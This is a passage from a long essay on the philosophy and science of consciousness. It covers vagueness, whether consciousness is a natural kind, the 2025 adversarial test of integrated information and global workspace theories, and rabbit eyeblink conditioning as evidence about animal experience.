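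Papineau thinks the vagueness lies in our concepts. In a 2002 passage that Anthis quotes, he says that there is nothing vague about "how it is for the octopus itself". This is easy to accept for pain, since an octopus might have a definite sensation that is only partly like human pain, and our word might not cover the case. It is harder to accept for consciousness, because if there is a definite way things are *for the octopus*, it seems to have experiences already. Papineau answers that cats, slugs, plants and stones all have their own "modes of being", and that the phrase "like something to be" draws no sharp line among them. But a stone's mode of being is presumably just the state it is in, which is not what most people want to know about the octopus. He suspects that people who press the point still think of experience as something over and above matter. That may be true of many of them,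 but a materialist could also press it, believing that the human examples of consciousness do share one particular process.

According to Mole, in *Supervaluation for Papineau's Phenomenal Concepts*, José Luis Bermúdez objected that Papineau cannot say both that pain is a material property and that no particular material property is definitely pain. Mole answers that "pain is a material property" can be true on every acceptable way of making "pain" precise, even if no statement identifying pain with a particular material property is true on all of them. In Mole's example, a multinational buys Jones's Brewery and moves production elsewhere, and there may be no answer to whether the new beer is still Jones's beer. So even before the sale, it was unsettled whether "Jones's beer" meant beer made by the original process. Drinkers could still say "This is Jones's beer" and be right, because it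 was true on either meaning.

Mole's answer also shows why Anthis's second premise supports a weaker conclusion than he thinks. A word can be imprecise and still definitely apply to anything that falls under it on every reasonable reading.

### What omniscience would settle

Anthis and Papineau both use an all-knowing being to distinguish vague questions from merely difficult ones. Nobody will ever find out what George Washington ate for breakfast on a particular morning, but an all-knowing being would know. Anthis thinks even this being could not answer the question about the rabbit.

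If Chalmers is right that experience is a basic feature of the world, an all-knowing being would know whether the rabbit had it. Anthis says that his argument does not assume materialism, because people would still have to decide whether to call any non-physical feature "consciousness". But if the woman's terror involved such a feature, it would be natural to say that she had been pointing to it all along. If materialism is true, the being knows everything about the rabbit's brain, and the only remaining question is what the word refers to. The thought experiment therefore gives no separate support to Anthis's conclusion, because one can say that the being could not answer only if one has already decided that the word is too vague.

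### The argument that experience is on or off

Many philosophers feel that experience cannot have unclear cases. In *Vagueness and Zombies*, Simon writes that asking whether a creature is conscious is like asking whether a light is on. A light can be dim and still be on. *The Negative Semantic Argument* makes a similar point about a patient going under an anaesthetic. Even if the patient is only partly awake, there is definitely something it is like to be in that state.

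Simon turns this intuition into an argument. When something is a borderline case of a word, he says, a full enough description will show any competent speaker why. For example, in some contexts a man is borderline tall because he is five foot ten. But if zombies are conceivable, then whatever the physical description of a supposedly borderline conscious creature, one can conceive of a creature that fits it and definitely has no experience. So the physical description doesn't show that the case is borderline. A description of how things feel to the creature doesn't show this either, since it already implies that the creature has experiences. Simon concludes that "phenomenally conscious" has no borderline cases.

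This argument needs only that zombies are conceivable, so a materialist can't answer it by denying that they are possible. But it rules out only borderline cases, which competent speakers can in principle recognise. Simon distinguishes these from cases in which it is merely indeterminate whether a word applies, so his conclusion is compatible with the kind of indeterminacy that Papineau describes, which speakers couldn't detect however well they used the word "conscious".

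### Schwitzgebel's defence of borderline cases

Schwitzgebel thinks some creatures or states are neither definitely conscious nor definitely not. He begins with four options: nothing is conscious, everything is, a sharp line separates conscious things from the rest, or there are borderline cases. Most people who think consciousness depends on ordinary biological or functional processes reject the first two, so he concentrates on the sharp line.

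A sharp line between conscious and nonconscious beings is hard to justify because theories of consciousness nearly always appeal to something that comes in degrees, and none of them gives a reason to put the cutoff at one exact point. In global workspace theory, for instance, information can be available to more or fewer parts of the brain, and even snails and jellyfish use nerve signals to coordinate their whole bodies.

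When water freezes, many of its properties change together. Schwitzgebel finds no such break between one animal species and the next or in a child's development, and people do not always fall asleep or go under anaesthetic in one sudden step. This counts against comparing the start of consciousness to freezing, as a defender of the sharp line might. If consciousness arrived all at once while memory, attention and behaviour hardly changed, it would seem to make almost no difference to what anyone does.

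The change might instead be tiny, like the difference between having no money and having one penny. Schwitzgebel asks which animal has only a penny's worth of experience. A lizard sees in considerable detail, so if it has any visual experience, it presumably has a good deal. The same goes for ants and snails. Looking for the smallest experience leads to ever simpler systems, until we come close to saying that everything is conscious.

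Schwitzgebel's opponents will reply that nobody can imagine a half-present experience. He agrees, but thinks it is unfair to demand that anyone do so. To imagine what a state is like, one has to imagine that it is definitely like something, and a borderline state is not definitely like anything. He compares the demand to a schoolchild's rejecting imaginary numbers because nobody can count 3*i* sheep. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* adds that when people imagine an experience from the inside, they put themselves in a state that resembles it. An attempt to imagine a borderline experience would then be borderline at best.

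The book under review, by the philosopher Michael Tye, tries to satisfy both sides. Tye thinks consciousness must be sharp but no arrangement of matter has a boundary sharp enough to produce it, so he attributes a simple form of it to the basic constituents of matter. In his view, complex creatures acquire it when their mental states are "poised" to guide action. The reviewer objects that being poised is also a matter of degree, so Tye still needs an arbitrary cutoff. The reviewer also compares the belief that consciousness is sharp to the older belief that nothing could be borderline alive. People believed this when they thought life required a vital force, but few now have trouble accepting viruses as borderline cases.

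Schwitzgebel's argument is persuasive to anyone who shares his starting point, but he has no independent proof of that starting point. He admits that a philosopher who is certain that experience has no borderline cases can reverse the argument and conclude that consciousness does not depend on ordinary brain processes in the way most scientists suppose.

Schwitzgebel and Papineau both think some cases are unclear, but they disagree about why. Schwitzgebel thinks the examples share one obvious property, and that it is unclear only how far that property extends, just as it is unclear where green becomes blue. Papineau thinks it is unclear which property the word "consciousness" refers to. Both could be right, since each of Papineau's candidate properties might also have vague boundaries.

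### Disputes about a word

Brown and Papineau's claim that illusionists and other materialists disagree only about a word rests on a general account of why the meanings of words stay unsettled. Chemists have never had to decide whether having a nucleus is part of what "atom" means, because all atoms have one and the word picks out the same particles either way. They would have to decide only if some atoms turned out to lack a nucleus. For centuries, most people were similarly confident that experience was non-physical, so they didn't need to decide whether "conscious" *meant* something non-physical. Materialists don't share that confidence, so they do have to decide.

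One can test whether a dispute is more than verbal by trying to state it without the disputed word. Brown and Papineau do this for free will. Philosophers who disagree about whether "free" choices can obey physical laws can still ask whether it is right to punish people whose choices do obey them. For consciousness, one can ask whether a perfect physical duplicate of a person would be like that person in every respect. Illusionists and other materialists say yes, and Chalmers says no.

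Center on Long-Term Risk's *The Eliminativist Approach to Consciousness* (2014) goes further. It holds that reducing consciousness to physical processes, eliminating it, and finding traces of it in all computation all say the same thing about the world. In support, it quotes Chalmers calling one such difference "terminological". But Chalmers was comparing eliminativists with materialists who *define* consciousness by its functions. His remark doesn't cover the materialists whom Brown and Papineau discuss, because they don't define it that way.

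Brown and Papineau are probably right about the bare claim that consciousness does or does not exist. But illusionists say more than that. Frankish suggests that introspection bundles a complicated state into one simple feel, and this psychological claim could be true or false whatever people decide to call conscious.

It is also easy to call a dispute verbal too soon. Gottlieb argued in an article that higher-order theorists and their opponents were disagreeing only about words, but in *Reply to Commentators* (2020) he reported that he had begun to lose confidence in this claim shortly after the article came out.

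### Is this rabbit conscious?

If experience is always either on or off, the question of whether the rabbit is conscious has a true answer, even if nobody ever learns it. Someone can then sensibly say there is a 90% chance that the rabbit is conscious, and new evidence can raise or lower the figure.

Anthis would call that percentage incoherent. He separates the question of what mental capacities the rabbit has from the question of which capacities people want to count as consciousness. Biologists can investigate the first, but people have to decide the second. His own list of capacities includes learning from rewards, pursuing goals and having mood-like states. The Center on Long-Term Risk treats pain the same way, and recommends describing what an animal's nervous system does instead of answering yes or no to whether it feels pain.

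In Papineau's view, whether there is a true answer about rabbits depends on whether the acceptable meanings of "conscious" agree about them. *No way into Moggy's mind*, a Times Higher Education review of his 2002 book, reports him as saying that even an omniscient God could not decide whether a cat is conscious. Brown and Papineau are more cautious, saying it may be clear that a cat's sensitivity to its surroundings and control of its actions are enough for consciousness, in which case cats are conscious under every acceptable meaning. If so, a rabbit that spots a hawk and bolts for its burrow is probably conscious too.

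Schwitzgebel's view allows a third answer besides yes and no, which is that an animal is a borderline case of consciousness. If consciousness requires sophisticated self-representation, even social mammals might be borderline. If the flexible learning found in bees is enough, the borderline cases are more likely to be snails and slugs, and a rabbit is far from borderline. Anyone who assigns probabilities to the answers should therefore give some to the third.

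None of these arguments shows that the question about the rabbit has no true answer. How much the vagueness matters depends partly on what the clear human cases have in common. Anthis imagines that researchers find a single circuit in every conscious adult, and that people whose circuit is switched off say nothing has changed except that it no longer feels like anything to be them. He thinks this is extremely unlikely, but concedes that the vagueness would hardly matter in practice if it happened.

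## Whether consciousness is a natural kind that science can study

The circuit that Anthis imagines would make consciousness a *natural kind*, a group whose members share an underlying nature, so that what researchers learn about some members applies to the rest. Gold is a natural kind, unlike weeds. Some philosophers of science think the research so far suggests that consciousness is more like weeds, and they want researchers to stop using the word "consciousness".

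### Denying the thing and dropping the word

In *Eliminativism about consciousness*, Irvine and Sprevak (2018) distinguish *discourse eliminativism*, the proposal that scientists stop using the word "consciousness", from *entity eliminativism*, the claim that consciousness doesn't exist. Someone can accept either one without the other. The physicist Ernst Mach did not believe in atoms but thought physicists should keep talking about them because it helped them make predictions. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner allowed that inner mental states exist but thought psychologists could explain behaviour without them.

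Illusionists can deny that phenomenal consciousness exists and still let scientists talk about it, as Mach did with atoms. Frankish, an illusionist, does not conclude that scientists must stop talking about phenomenal consciousness. Irvine and Sprevak agree with him, and remark that a psychologist studying children's dreams might want to talk about Santa Claus, even though he does not exist.

Irvine and Sprevak add that scientists rarely give up a concept until someone offers a better one. A critic of "consciousness" therefore has to show that the word causes trouble and that researchers would do better with other terms.

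### Languages without the concept

One complaint is that the concept of consciousness is parochial. In her 1988 paper "Yishi, Duh, Um, and Consciousness", Kathleen Wilkes found no synonym for "phenomenal consciousness" in several languages. Bayne explains that *yishi* is perhaps the closest Mandarin word to "consciousness", and that *duh* and *um* are Croatian words proposed as translations of "mind". He adds an example from the region around Santiago, the Mapudungun word *rakizuam*, which covers part of the meaning of "consciousness" but also includes an awareness of depending on other people and on the natural world. Bayne wonders how debates about other minds would have gone if Mapudungun had become the language of science.

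Despite this, the concept may still refer to something. Speakers of ancient Greek knew what it was to see colours, dream and be afraid, so they could have followed most of Schwitzgebel's list of examples, even though they had no word for what the examples have in common. Finding out whether the examples share an underlying nature requires studying brains rather than vocabulary.

Bayne's main worry is that "consciousness" may not group things that belong together, and this worry does not depend on translation. In September 2026 he left open whether the term belongs in science. He had also left this open in 2021, when he and the philosopher Nicholas Shea proposed a way to find out.

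### Irvine's case against the concept

Elizabeth Irvine bases her objection on laboratory research. In her thesis, *Consciousness Science*, and a 2012 book, she sets the hard problem aside and judges consciousness research by the standards of other sciences.

Irvine begins with the conflict between measures of consciousness. Forced-choice tests give stable results, but by this measure people are conscious of things they deny seeing. Reports better reflect what people believe about their own experience, but they vary with the rewards for a right answer, the wording of the question and the subject's training. Irvine thinks more training only replaces one bias with another. Researchers could choose one measure and define consciousness by it, but that would assume an answer to the question they set out to investigate.

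The conflict over how to measure consciousness also leads researchers to disagree about its mechanism in the brain. A lenient measure tends to pick out early activity in the sensory areas, while a strict one picks out later activity related to attention.

Irvine also thinks that researchers misuse *dissociations*, cases in which one ability fails while another survives. If a brain injury left a woman able to recognise objects but not faces, psychologists would normally infer that the two abilities depend on different processes, and would revise their list of mental capacities. According to Kozuch's (2013) review of her book, Irvine complains that consciousness researchers keep the division between conscious and unconscious fixed, whatever dissociations they find. For example, the blindsight patient DB could point to lights that he said he didn't see, which might mean that pointing at a light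 and describing it are separate capacities. Researchers have instead asked whether his pointing was conscious or unconscious, which assumes a division that the evidence might have led them to change.

Irvine concludes that the different measures pick out a mixture of sensory processing, attention, decision-making, report and self-monitoring, which have no more in common than any other assortment of mental processes. Psychologists already have names for these processes, and she thinks relabelling them as subtypes of consciousness would be "of little practical or explanatory benefit". She would rather name each phenomenon after the way researchers measure it, such as success in a forced-choice task or a confidence rating. Existing findings would still hold as findings about several distinct capacities.

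This is good advice for writing up an experiment, because readers can see exactly what the researchers measured. It works less well as a replacement for the concept. Two measures of the same thing can disagree because one is inaccurate, as early thermometers did. And when confidence ratings and free reports agree, it is probably because both depend on something else, which researchers will want to investigate and name.

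The point about dissociations is harder to answer, since nothing in the data requires a simple division into conscious and unconscious. But researchers can keep the division and allow degrees between the two, as the Perceptual Awareness Scale already does.

Irvine also doubts that anyone will find brain processes whose contents match the contents of experience. The brain handles information in many overlapping and sometimes inconsistent streams, whereas most researchers assume that experience is unified and consistent. Kozuch replies that some of the streams might form a coherent subset that matches experience. He thinks Irvine has found real faults in the research but has probably not shown that a science of consciousness is impossible.

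### The natural-kind strategy

Doctors once diagnosed hepatitis from jaundice, fever, the patient's history and an examination of the abdomen. Investigators then noticed patterns in the cases. One variety came in outbreaks and seemed to spread through contamination with faeces. Another took longer to develop and had no obvious chain of transmission until researchers connected it with blood transfusions. Investigators looked for the causes of these patterns and found different viruses. Doctors now test for the viruses, and can rely on the result even when the symptoms suggest a different diagnosis.

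Bayne and Shea (2021), in *Consciousness, Concepts and Natural Kinds*, recommend the same strategy for consciousness. Researchers would start with features that accompany consciousness in clear cases, such as being able to report something, act on it deliberately and remember it later. They would then add less obvious candidates, such as learning that one stimulus predicts another, which seems to require awareness of both stimuli, or at least to be much easier with it.

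The next step is to check whether these features come and go together, both when people fall asleep or wake up and when they become aware of one thing rather than another. If they do, researchers would look for the cause, which might be a particular way of processing information or something about how neurons work. They could then look for the same cause in a baby, a brain-damaged patient or an animal that shows few of the original features. *Natural kind reasoning in consciousness science* (McKilliam, 2024) recommends this approach as an alternative to settling on a theory of consciousness first.

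Bayne and Shea contrast their strategy with a proposal by Dehaene, Hakwan Lau and Sid Kouider, who would stop asking whether a system is conscious and instead ask whether information is available throughout it and whether it monitors itself. These questions are easier to study. But Bayne and Shea say nobody has shown that the two capacities together account for what people meant by "consciousness", so researchers who ask these questions instead may be studying something else. The same objection applies to Irvine's vocabulary.

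The strategy also makes the lack of a definition less worrying. MIT News' *Why are we conscious?* quotes Matthias Michel, who told *Nature* in November 2026 that definitions "come at the end of the scientific process, not at the beginning". Scientists couldn't define hepatitis B by its virus until they had found the virus. This is a fair answer to critics who want a precise definition before research starts, but the research may never produce one. Chemists once investigated phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off, and eventually dropped the word.

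### One kind, several or none

Bayne and Shea use a fairly permissive definition of a natural kind. Its members' features only have to cluster more than chance would produce, and for one reason. Animals of one species qualify because they inherited their common features from the same ancestors. The members need not share a single essence, as samples of gold do. A natural kind in this sense can have borderline cases, so Schwitzgebel's view of consciousness is compatible with the definition.

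Consciousness would be one natural kind if its features appeared and disappeared together across sleep, anaesthesia, brain damage and changes in what a person notices, and if a single mechanism explained why. Someone who knew that a patient had a few of these features could then predict the others.

Consciousness would be several natural kinds if its features formed separate clusters with separate causes, as the varieties of hepatitis did. Scientists would then probably split the term, as they once separated heat from temperature. *Pluralism within limits* argues that a science of several kinds of consciousness is workable only if the kinds are limited in number and systematically related. Otherwise researchers could list the kinds but would have no model of them.

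If the features varied independently, or occurred together for different reasons in different cases, consciousness would not be a natural kind. Irvine would then be right about the word "consciousness", even if everyone still had experiences.

Critics doubt that the strategy can deliver a trustworthy answer. Phillips argues that researchers disagree from the start about what counts as evidence of consciousness, and that their choice could change how many clusters they find. Bayne and Shea reply that nearly all researchers accept verbal report, deliberate action and memory for events as evidence. If consciousness is a real kind, Bayne and Shea expect different groups of researchers to converge on the same result as each group adds more features. They admit that this might not happen, and say that the only way to find out is to try.

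Davoody Beni (2026), in *The flawed logic of theory-free natural kind reasoning*, objects that the method cannot be neutral between theories, because it involves finding the best explanation of a cluster, and people judge explanations using theories they already hold. This is true, but it need not be a serious problem, because much of the theory that researchers need is about things like how memory and attention work, which supporters of rival theories of consciousness can agree on.

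Block's puzzle is a more serious problem for this strategy. If people have experiences that they cannot report, researchers will have classified those experiences as unconscious from the start. The features they study might then cluster around access, but this would not be evidence that experience requires access. The strategy is therefore better suited to testing whether access consciousness is a natural kind than to settling how access relates to experience.

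All the clear cases are also human. *How to discover the natural kind of consciousness under population shifts* points out that assumptions which let researchers generalise from one person to another do not automatically hold for anything else. Bayne and Shea compare this with nitrogen, which is a gas whenever we ordinarily encounter it. Once chemists understood what gives nitrogen its properties, they could see that being a gas depends on temperature and pressure. Similarly, researchers could work out which features of consciousness belong only to humans or mammals if they knew *why* the features go together, but not if they knew only that they do.

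### The 2025 test of two theories

Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues presented their first results on the night Koch lost his bet and published the full study two years later, as *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (2025). They worked with supporters of both theories, including Dehaene and Tononi. Everyone agreed beforehand on what each theory predicted and what would count as a failure. Researchers committed to neither theory then collected and analysed the data.

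Of the 256 participants, 120 lay in a scanner that measures blood flow in the brain and 102 sat under sensors that pick up the brain's magnetic fields (magnetoencephalography, or MEG). The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. All of them watched a series of faces, objects, letters and made-up characters. Each picture faced left, right or forwards and stayed on screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. Participants had to respond only to two targets, such as a particular face and a particular object. They could see every picture clearly, so a faint experience could not explain a missing brain signal.

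The mathematical or computational core of either theory is difficult to test directly, so the predictions were about the brain. Supporters of integrated information theory expect to find the basis of consciousness mainly at the back of the cortex, while supporters of global workspace theory emphasise the prefrontal cortex.

| Question | Integrated information theory | Global workspace theory |
|---|---|---|
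| Where is the information about the picture? | At the back of the cortex. This held for category and orientation, and adding prefrontal data gave no improvement. | In the prefrontal cortex. This held for category but not for identity. Orientation showed up only faintly, in MEG. |
| What happens while the picture stays up? | Activity at the back continues for as long as the picture does. This held for category, but information about orientation faded. | The prefrontal cortex responds when the picture appears and again when it disappears. The second response was missing. |
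| Which areas synchronise? | Visual areas at the back, for as long as the picture lasts. The synchrony was only brief. | Visual areas and the prefrontal cortex, briefly. This failed on the agreed measure but held on an exploratory one. |

Using signals from electrodes at the back of the brain, a computer could distinguish whether a patient was looking at a face or an object with over 95% accuracy, for about as long as the picture stayed up. With prefrontal electrodes, accuracy was about 70%, and only for a few tenths of a second. Even at the back, only 25 of 657 electrodes tracked how long a picture stayed up. In the main analysis, none of the 655 prefrontal electrodes responded in the predicted way to both the appearance and the disappearance of a picture.

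That last result is a serious problem for global workspace theory. When a picture vanishes, the person's experience changes, so the workspace should respond. The method was sensitive enough to detect a response, since many of the prefrontal electrodes had responded when the same pictures appeared, and electrodes in the visual areas responded when they disappeared. The missing synchrony is somewhat weaker evidence against integrated information theory, because only 12 electrodes were in the earliest visual areas, and 472 were in the prefrontal cortex.

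The successful predictions also give the theories little support. Many theories predict that the visual areas hold information about what a person sees. Because everyone saw all the pictures, the experiment did not compare conscious with unconscious perception, and Ferrante and colleagues say they aimed to challenge the two theories rather than find the neural basis of consciousness. *Beyond Cortical Signatures* concludes that the test reveals more about the field's measurements than about its theories, since other theories make some of the same predictions about the brain.

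Ferrante and colleagues declined to name a winner. They note that supporters of either theory could revise its claims about the brain and keep its core. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes the next test, which uses monkeys and mice. The results will bear on consciousness only if these animals are conscious, and neither theory's supporters can infer that from the human data.

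### The charge that integrated information theory is unscientific

In September 2023, soon after the experiment's first results came out, more than 100 academics signed an open letter about integrated information theory. Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* reproduces some of it. The signatories grant that the theory may have intellectual merit, but they say it should be labeled "pseudoscience" until it can be tested as a whole. They think the experiment tested only side assumptions that many other theories share. They also note that, on some interpretations, the theory implies that even plants are conscious.

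IIT-Concerned, Klincewicz and colleagues (2025) defended the charge in *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?*, and Tononi and colleagues answered in the same journal. The New York Times (2025) quotes their complaint that the letter "had much fervor and little fact". Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025), in *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, examined the accusation critically and looked for lessons for the field in the quarrel. Seth, who has criticised the theory himself, mentions a survey in Nautilus, conducted at the field's main conference, in which nearly half of respondents called the theory definitely or probably promising.

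The critics are right that the experiment left the core of the theory untested. But Ferrante and colleagues say the same about global workspace theory, so this can't be a reason to call only one of the two pseudoscientific. The theory's implication about plants is a reason to find it implausible, and would be a strong one if anyone could reliably check plants for experience. Tononi also agreed in advance on which results would count against the theory, which pseudoscientists don't usually do. A fairer test of whether the theory is scientific is how its supporters respond to the experiment's failure to find the synchrony they predicted.

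The charge is aimed at one theory, not at the concept of consciousness. The contributors to the 2025 comment include Michel, Phillips, Frankish and Lau, who have spent much of their careers on the subject. They object to the theory because they think a science of consciousness ought to meet a higher standard.

### Goodale and Owen on grand theories

Two other contributors to that comment, the neuroscientists Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen, have since extended the criticism to all the leading theories. Their paper, "Have Grand Theories of Consciousness Earned Their Keep?", appeared in *Neuron* in October 2026. Its working title was "All Theories of Consciousness Are Bullshit", according to Highfield (2026) in *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?*

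Goodale and Owen argue that the theories are often "too vague, too flexible, or too metaphysical to fail decisively". When a prediction fails, supporters can say that the theory is right and only its application to the brain was wrong. Goodale and Owen think this happened in the 2025 test, since both theories survived largely intact even though the data challenged them.

Goodale and Owen contrast this with Owen's work. Twenty years ago, he and his team gave the imagined-tennis test to a woman in a vegetative state, and she passed. No theory of consciousness had predicted this result. The team had started from a practical question, whether a scanner could detect awareness that doctors miss at the bedside. Goodale and Owen want more experiments like this, and theories built on the results. They point out that physics began with observations of falling bodies and the motions of the planets.

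The tennis experiment is a good example of research that didn't need a grand theory, but the perturbational complexity index grew out of ideas close to integrated information theory. A theory can suggest a useful measurement without being right. Highfield also mentions Seth's view that the adversarial test was worthwhile because it forced the theories into sharper focus.

The experiment also doesn't help anyone who wants to abandon the concept. Irvine could say it showed that a patient can follow instructions without moving. That would be accurate, but it would omit that the result mattered because doctors had assumed such patients were aware of nothing. Goodale, a former president of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness, and Owen, its next president, object to the order in which the field has done things.

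### Whether failed theories count against the concept

Scientists can reject a theory and keep studying its subject. Physicists gave up the idea that heat is a fluid but went on studying heat, because people had learned the word "heat" from fires and sunshine. Chemists had introduced the word "phlogiston" as part of a theory of burning, so when they gave up the theory, they gave up phlogiston too. If people can learn the word "consciousness" from examples such as pains and dreams, as Schwitzgebel thinks, it should survive the loss of any particular theory.

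If every attempt to find something common to the examples failed, we could reasonably suspect that there was nothing to find. The 2025 results don't justify that suspicion, because they count against only two specific proposals about where and when the brain produces experience, and other proposals remain.

Ludwig (2025), in *Against the Search for a General Theory of Consciousness*, argues that no general theory will succeed, because it would have to identify features that every conscious being has and no unconscious process shares. Ludwig gives counterexamples to the current theories. For example, integrated information theory treats every experience as a unified whole, but when coloured objects move past very fast, people report colours that seem detached from the objects. Ludwig still thinks the concept of consciousness explains a good deal, and recommends collecting markers of consciousness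 that each support a limited range of generalisations.

Researchers can work this way for now, but if the markers shared no underlying basis, it would be unclear why they were all markers of the *same* thing. Ludwig's approach therefore postpones the question of whether consciousness is one kind or several.

The evidence so far supports some uses of the concept better than others. Several signs agree on whether a person is conscious at all, as we would expect if a single process lay behind them. The complexity index, for example, closely matches what people later report about sleep and anaesthesia. But measures of whether someone is conscious of a particular light or letter conflict, and most of the conflicts that trouble Irvine are of this sort. It would be premature to drop the concept because of this second question when it does well on the first. The question people ask about rabbits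 is the first one, whether they are conscious at all, although the evidence that the signs agree comes almost entirely from humans.

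## Whether rabbits have experiences

Rabbits can't tell us what they experience, so anyone who thinks they are conscious has to reason from what rabbits share with people. Rabbits are a useful test of this reasoning because they are mammals and neuroscientists have spent decades studying how they learn to blink at a sound.

### The argument from similarity

Most people who think the rabbit in the field was frightened by the hawk rely on something like this argument.

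1. People's experiences depend on their brains. When people are afraid, their hearts race, they try to escape, and they stay wary afterwards.
2. Rabbits behave in similar ways, and their brains have the same main parts, including a brainstem, a cerebellum, a hippocampus and a cortex.
3. Rabbits and people inherited these parts from a common ancestor, so the parts probably work in similar ways.
4. Therefore rabbits probably have experiences, including something like fear.

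The premise about ancestry matters because similar abilities can have different causes. Bekinschtein, Peeters and colleagues (2011), in *Sea Slugs, Subliminal Pictures, and Vegetative State Patients*, point out that wings evolved separately in insects, birds and bats. Similarly, a sea slug and a person may learn the same thing by different means. This is less likely for a rabbit and a person, whose brains inherited the same basic plan.

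The argument's weak point is that it generalises from a single species. Scientists can study many people, but people share many features, and experience might require any of them. It might need only a working brainstem, or it might need a cortex or the ability to think about one's own mind. This makes it hard to predict from human studies alone whether an animal that lacks some of these features has experiences.

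Human brain injuries help show which parts of the brain experience requires. People who have lost the hippocampus on both sides form few new memories, but they can still say what they see and feel, so experience does not require a hippocampus. Such cases are limited evidence about rabbits, however, because an injured human brain still differs from a rabbit's.

### How a rabbit learns to blink

A puff of air to the eye makes a rabbit blink. If a tone regularly comes just before the puff, the rabbit starts to blink at the tone, in time to protect its eye. Psychologists call this *eyeblink conditioning*. Weiss and Disterhoft (2015) explain in *Eyeblink Conditioning and Novel Object Recognition in the Rabbit* that rabbits suit these experiments because they tolerate restraint and have skulls large enough for long-term recordings from brain cells. Rabbits tend not to blink at the tone if tones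 and puffs come at random, so they must be learning that the two go together.

In *delay conditioning*, the tone and the puff overlap. For example, the tone may last 850 milliseconds, with the puff in the last 100. In *trace conditioning*, the tone stops before the puff starts. For example, the tone may last 250 milliseconds, followed by 500 milliseconds of silence and then the puff. In both examples, the puff starts 750 milliseconds after the tone starts. The gap makes trace conditioning harder to learn, and brain damage affects the two kinds of learning differently.

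| Damaged area | Delay conditioning | Trace conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| Deep nuclei of the cerebellum | The rabbit cannot learn, and loses any blinks it has learned. It still blinks at the puff itself. | The same |
| Hippocampus | The rabbit can still learn. | The rabbit cannot learn, or blinks too early to protect its eye. |
| Part of the prefrontal cortex | The rabbit can still learn if the tone is easy to notice. | The rabbit has trouble learning. |

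*Harnessing the power of theta* gives a likely reason for the difference. Activity in the cerebellum dies away within about 300 milliseconds of the end of a sound. After half a second of silence, no activity is left there to link the sound with the puff, so the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex have to help maintain the signal. The gap at which the hippocampus becomes necessary varies between species. Knuttinen (2001) reports that rats already need it at 250 milliseconds.

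Rabbits need the hippocampus to remember a trace-conditioned eyeblink soon after learning it, but not a month later. In *Hippocampectomy impairs the memory of recently but not remotely acquired trace eyeblink conditioned responses*, researchers trained rabbits with a 500-millisecond gap between the two stimuli and removed the hippocampus either a day or a month later. Rabbits that had the operation after a day lost most of what they had learned, while those that had it after a month did about as well as rabbits with an intact hippocampus.

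Simple conditioning needs even less of the brain. *What Is It Like to Be a Bass?*, a discussion of pain in fish, cites experiments in which rabbits learned to associate two stimuli after surgeons had disconnected or removed the upper part of their brains. If experience requires a cortex, these rabbits learned the association without experiencing anything.

### Trace learning and awareness in people

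In 1998 the neuroscientists Robert Clark and Larry Squire reported that people need to be aware of what they are learning in trace conditioning but not in delay conditioning. Their volunteers heard two sounds, only one of which predicted a puff of air. Afterwards, the researchers questioned them to find out who had noticed this. In trace conditioning, only the volunteers who had noticed learned to blink at the right sound, while in delay conditioning those who had not noticed learned too. Four patients with amnesia learned in delay conditioning but not in trace conditioning. Clark and Squire concluded that "trace conditioning requires the acquisition and retention of conscious knowledge", as quoted in *A neural model of normal and abnormal learning and memory consolidation*.

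Clark's *Eyeblink Classical Conditioning, Awareness, and Brain Systems* summarises this study and several that followed. In 1999 Clark and Squire told eight people beforehand how the sounds and puffs were related, and distracted nine others with a second task. In trace conditioning, the information helped people learn and the distraction hindered them, but distraction made no difference to delay conditioning. In another study, people pressed a button when they expected a puff, and their predictions improved as their blinking did.

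A 2001 experiment separated what people expected from what they had learned by playing tones in an irregular order, some with a puff and some without. After several puffs in a row, people tended to expect the next tone to come without a puff, much as a gambler who has lost several times thinks a win is due. Their blinks followed these mistaken expectations in trace conditioning but not in delay conditioning.

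The studies were small. In 1998 no group had more than seven people. In a later study with a single tone and 20 people in each group, the correlation between awareness and learning was 0.49 for trace conditioning and −0.13 for delay conditioning. The 95% confidence intervals, about 0.06 to 0.77 and −0.54 to 0.33, overlap. The results fit Clark and Squire's conclusion but leave considerable uncertainty.

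### Doubts about the link

*Awareness is necessary for differential trace and delay eyeblink conditioning in humans* (2011) reports two experiments that used Clark and Squire's procedure but got a different result. Only people who had noticed the relationship between the stimuli learned, in delay conditioning as well as trace conditioning. The researchers concluded that people have one coordinated learning system rather than separate conscious and unconscious systems.

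If this is right, awareness does not distinguish trace from delay conditioning in people. But rabbits can learn a simple association without most of the forebrain, so delay conditioning may not require awareness in every animal. Either these rabbits were aware of the relationship, or rabbits can learn it differently from people. The second seems more likely, and it could be true of trace conditioning too.

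Awareness is also difficult to measure. *Conditioning, awareness, and the hippocampus*, an early commentary, raised this problem about the 1998 study. Bekinschtein and colleagues explain that a questionnaire after the experiment may prompt people to work out a relationship they had not noticed at the time, while questions during the experiment may draw their attention to it.

Other researchers have tried to produce the learning with pictures or words that people do not consciously see. Bekinschtein and colleagues describe studies in which people's skin responded to hidden pictures of spiders, snakes or angry faces after experimenters had paired the pictures with electric shocks, but did not respond in this way to hidden pictures of neutral things. An experiment with hidden words gave contradictory results. When researchers tested awareness by whether people could tell a word from a blank,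 four of the eight people who could not do this learned, compared with two of the 18 who could. When they tested it by whether people could identify the word, one of the ten who could not learned, compared with seven of the 12 who could. The groups were too small for either result to settle much.

Bekinschtein and two co-authors had also tested 13 patients in a vegetative state. Two learned to blink only at the tone that predicted the puff, and four blinked at both tones. The patients who learned regained awareness later, and the researchers suspect they were already partly conscious. Sedated volunteers did not learn. But *Pain anticipation is a new behavioural sign of minimally conscious state* cites other studies that found trace conditioning in people who were asleep or anaesthetised.

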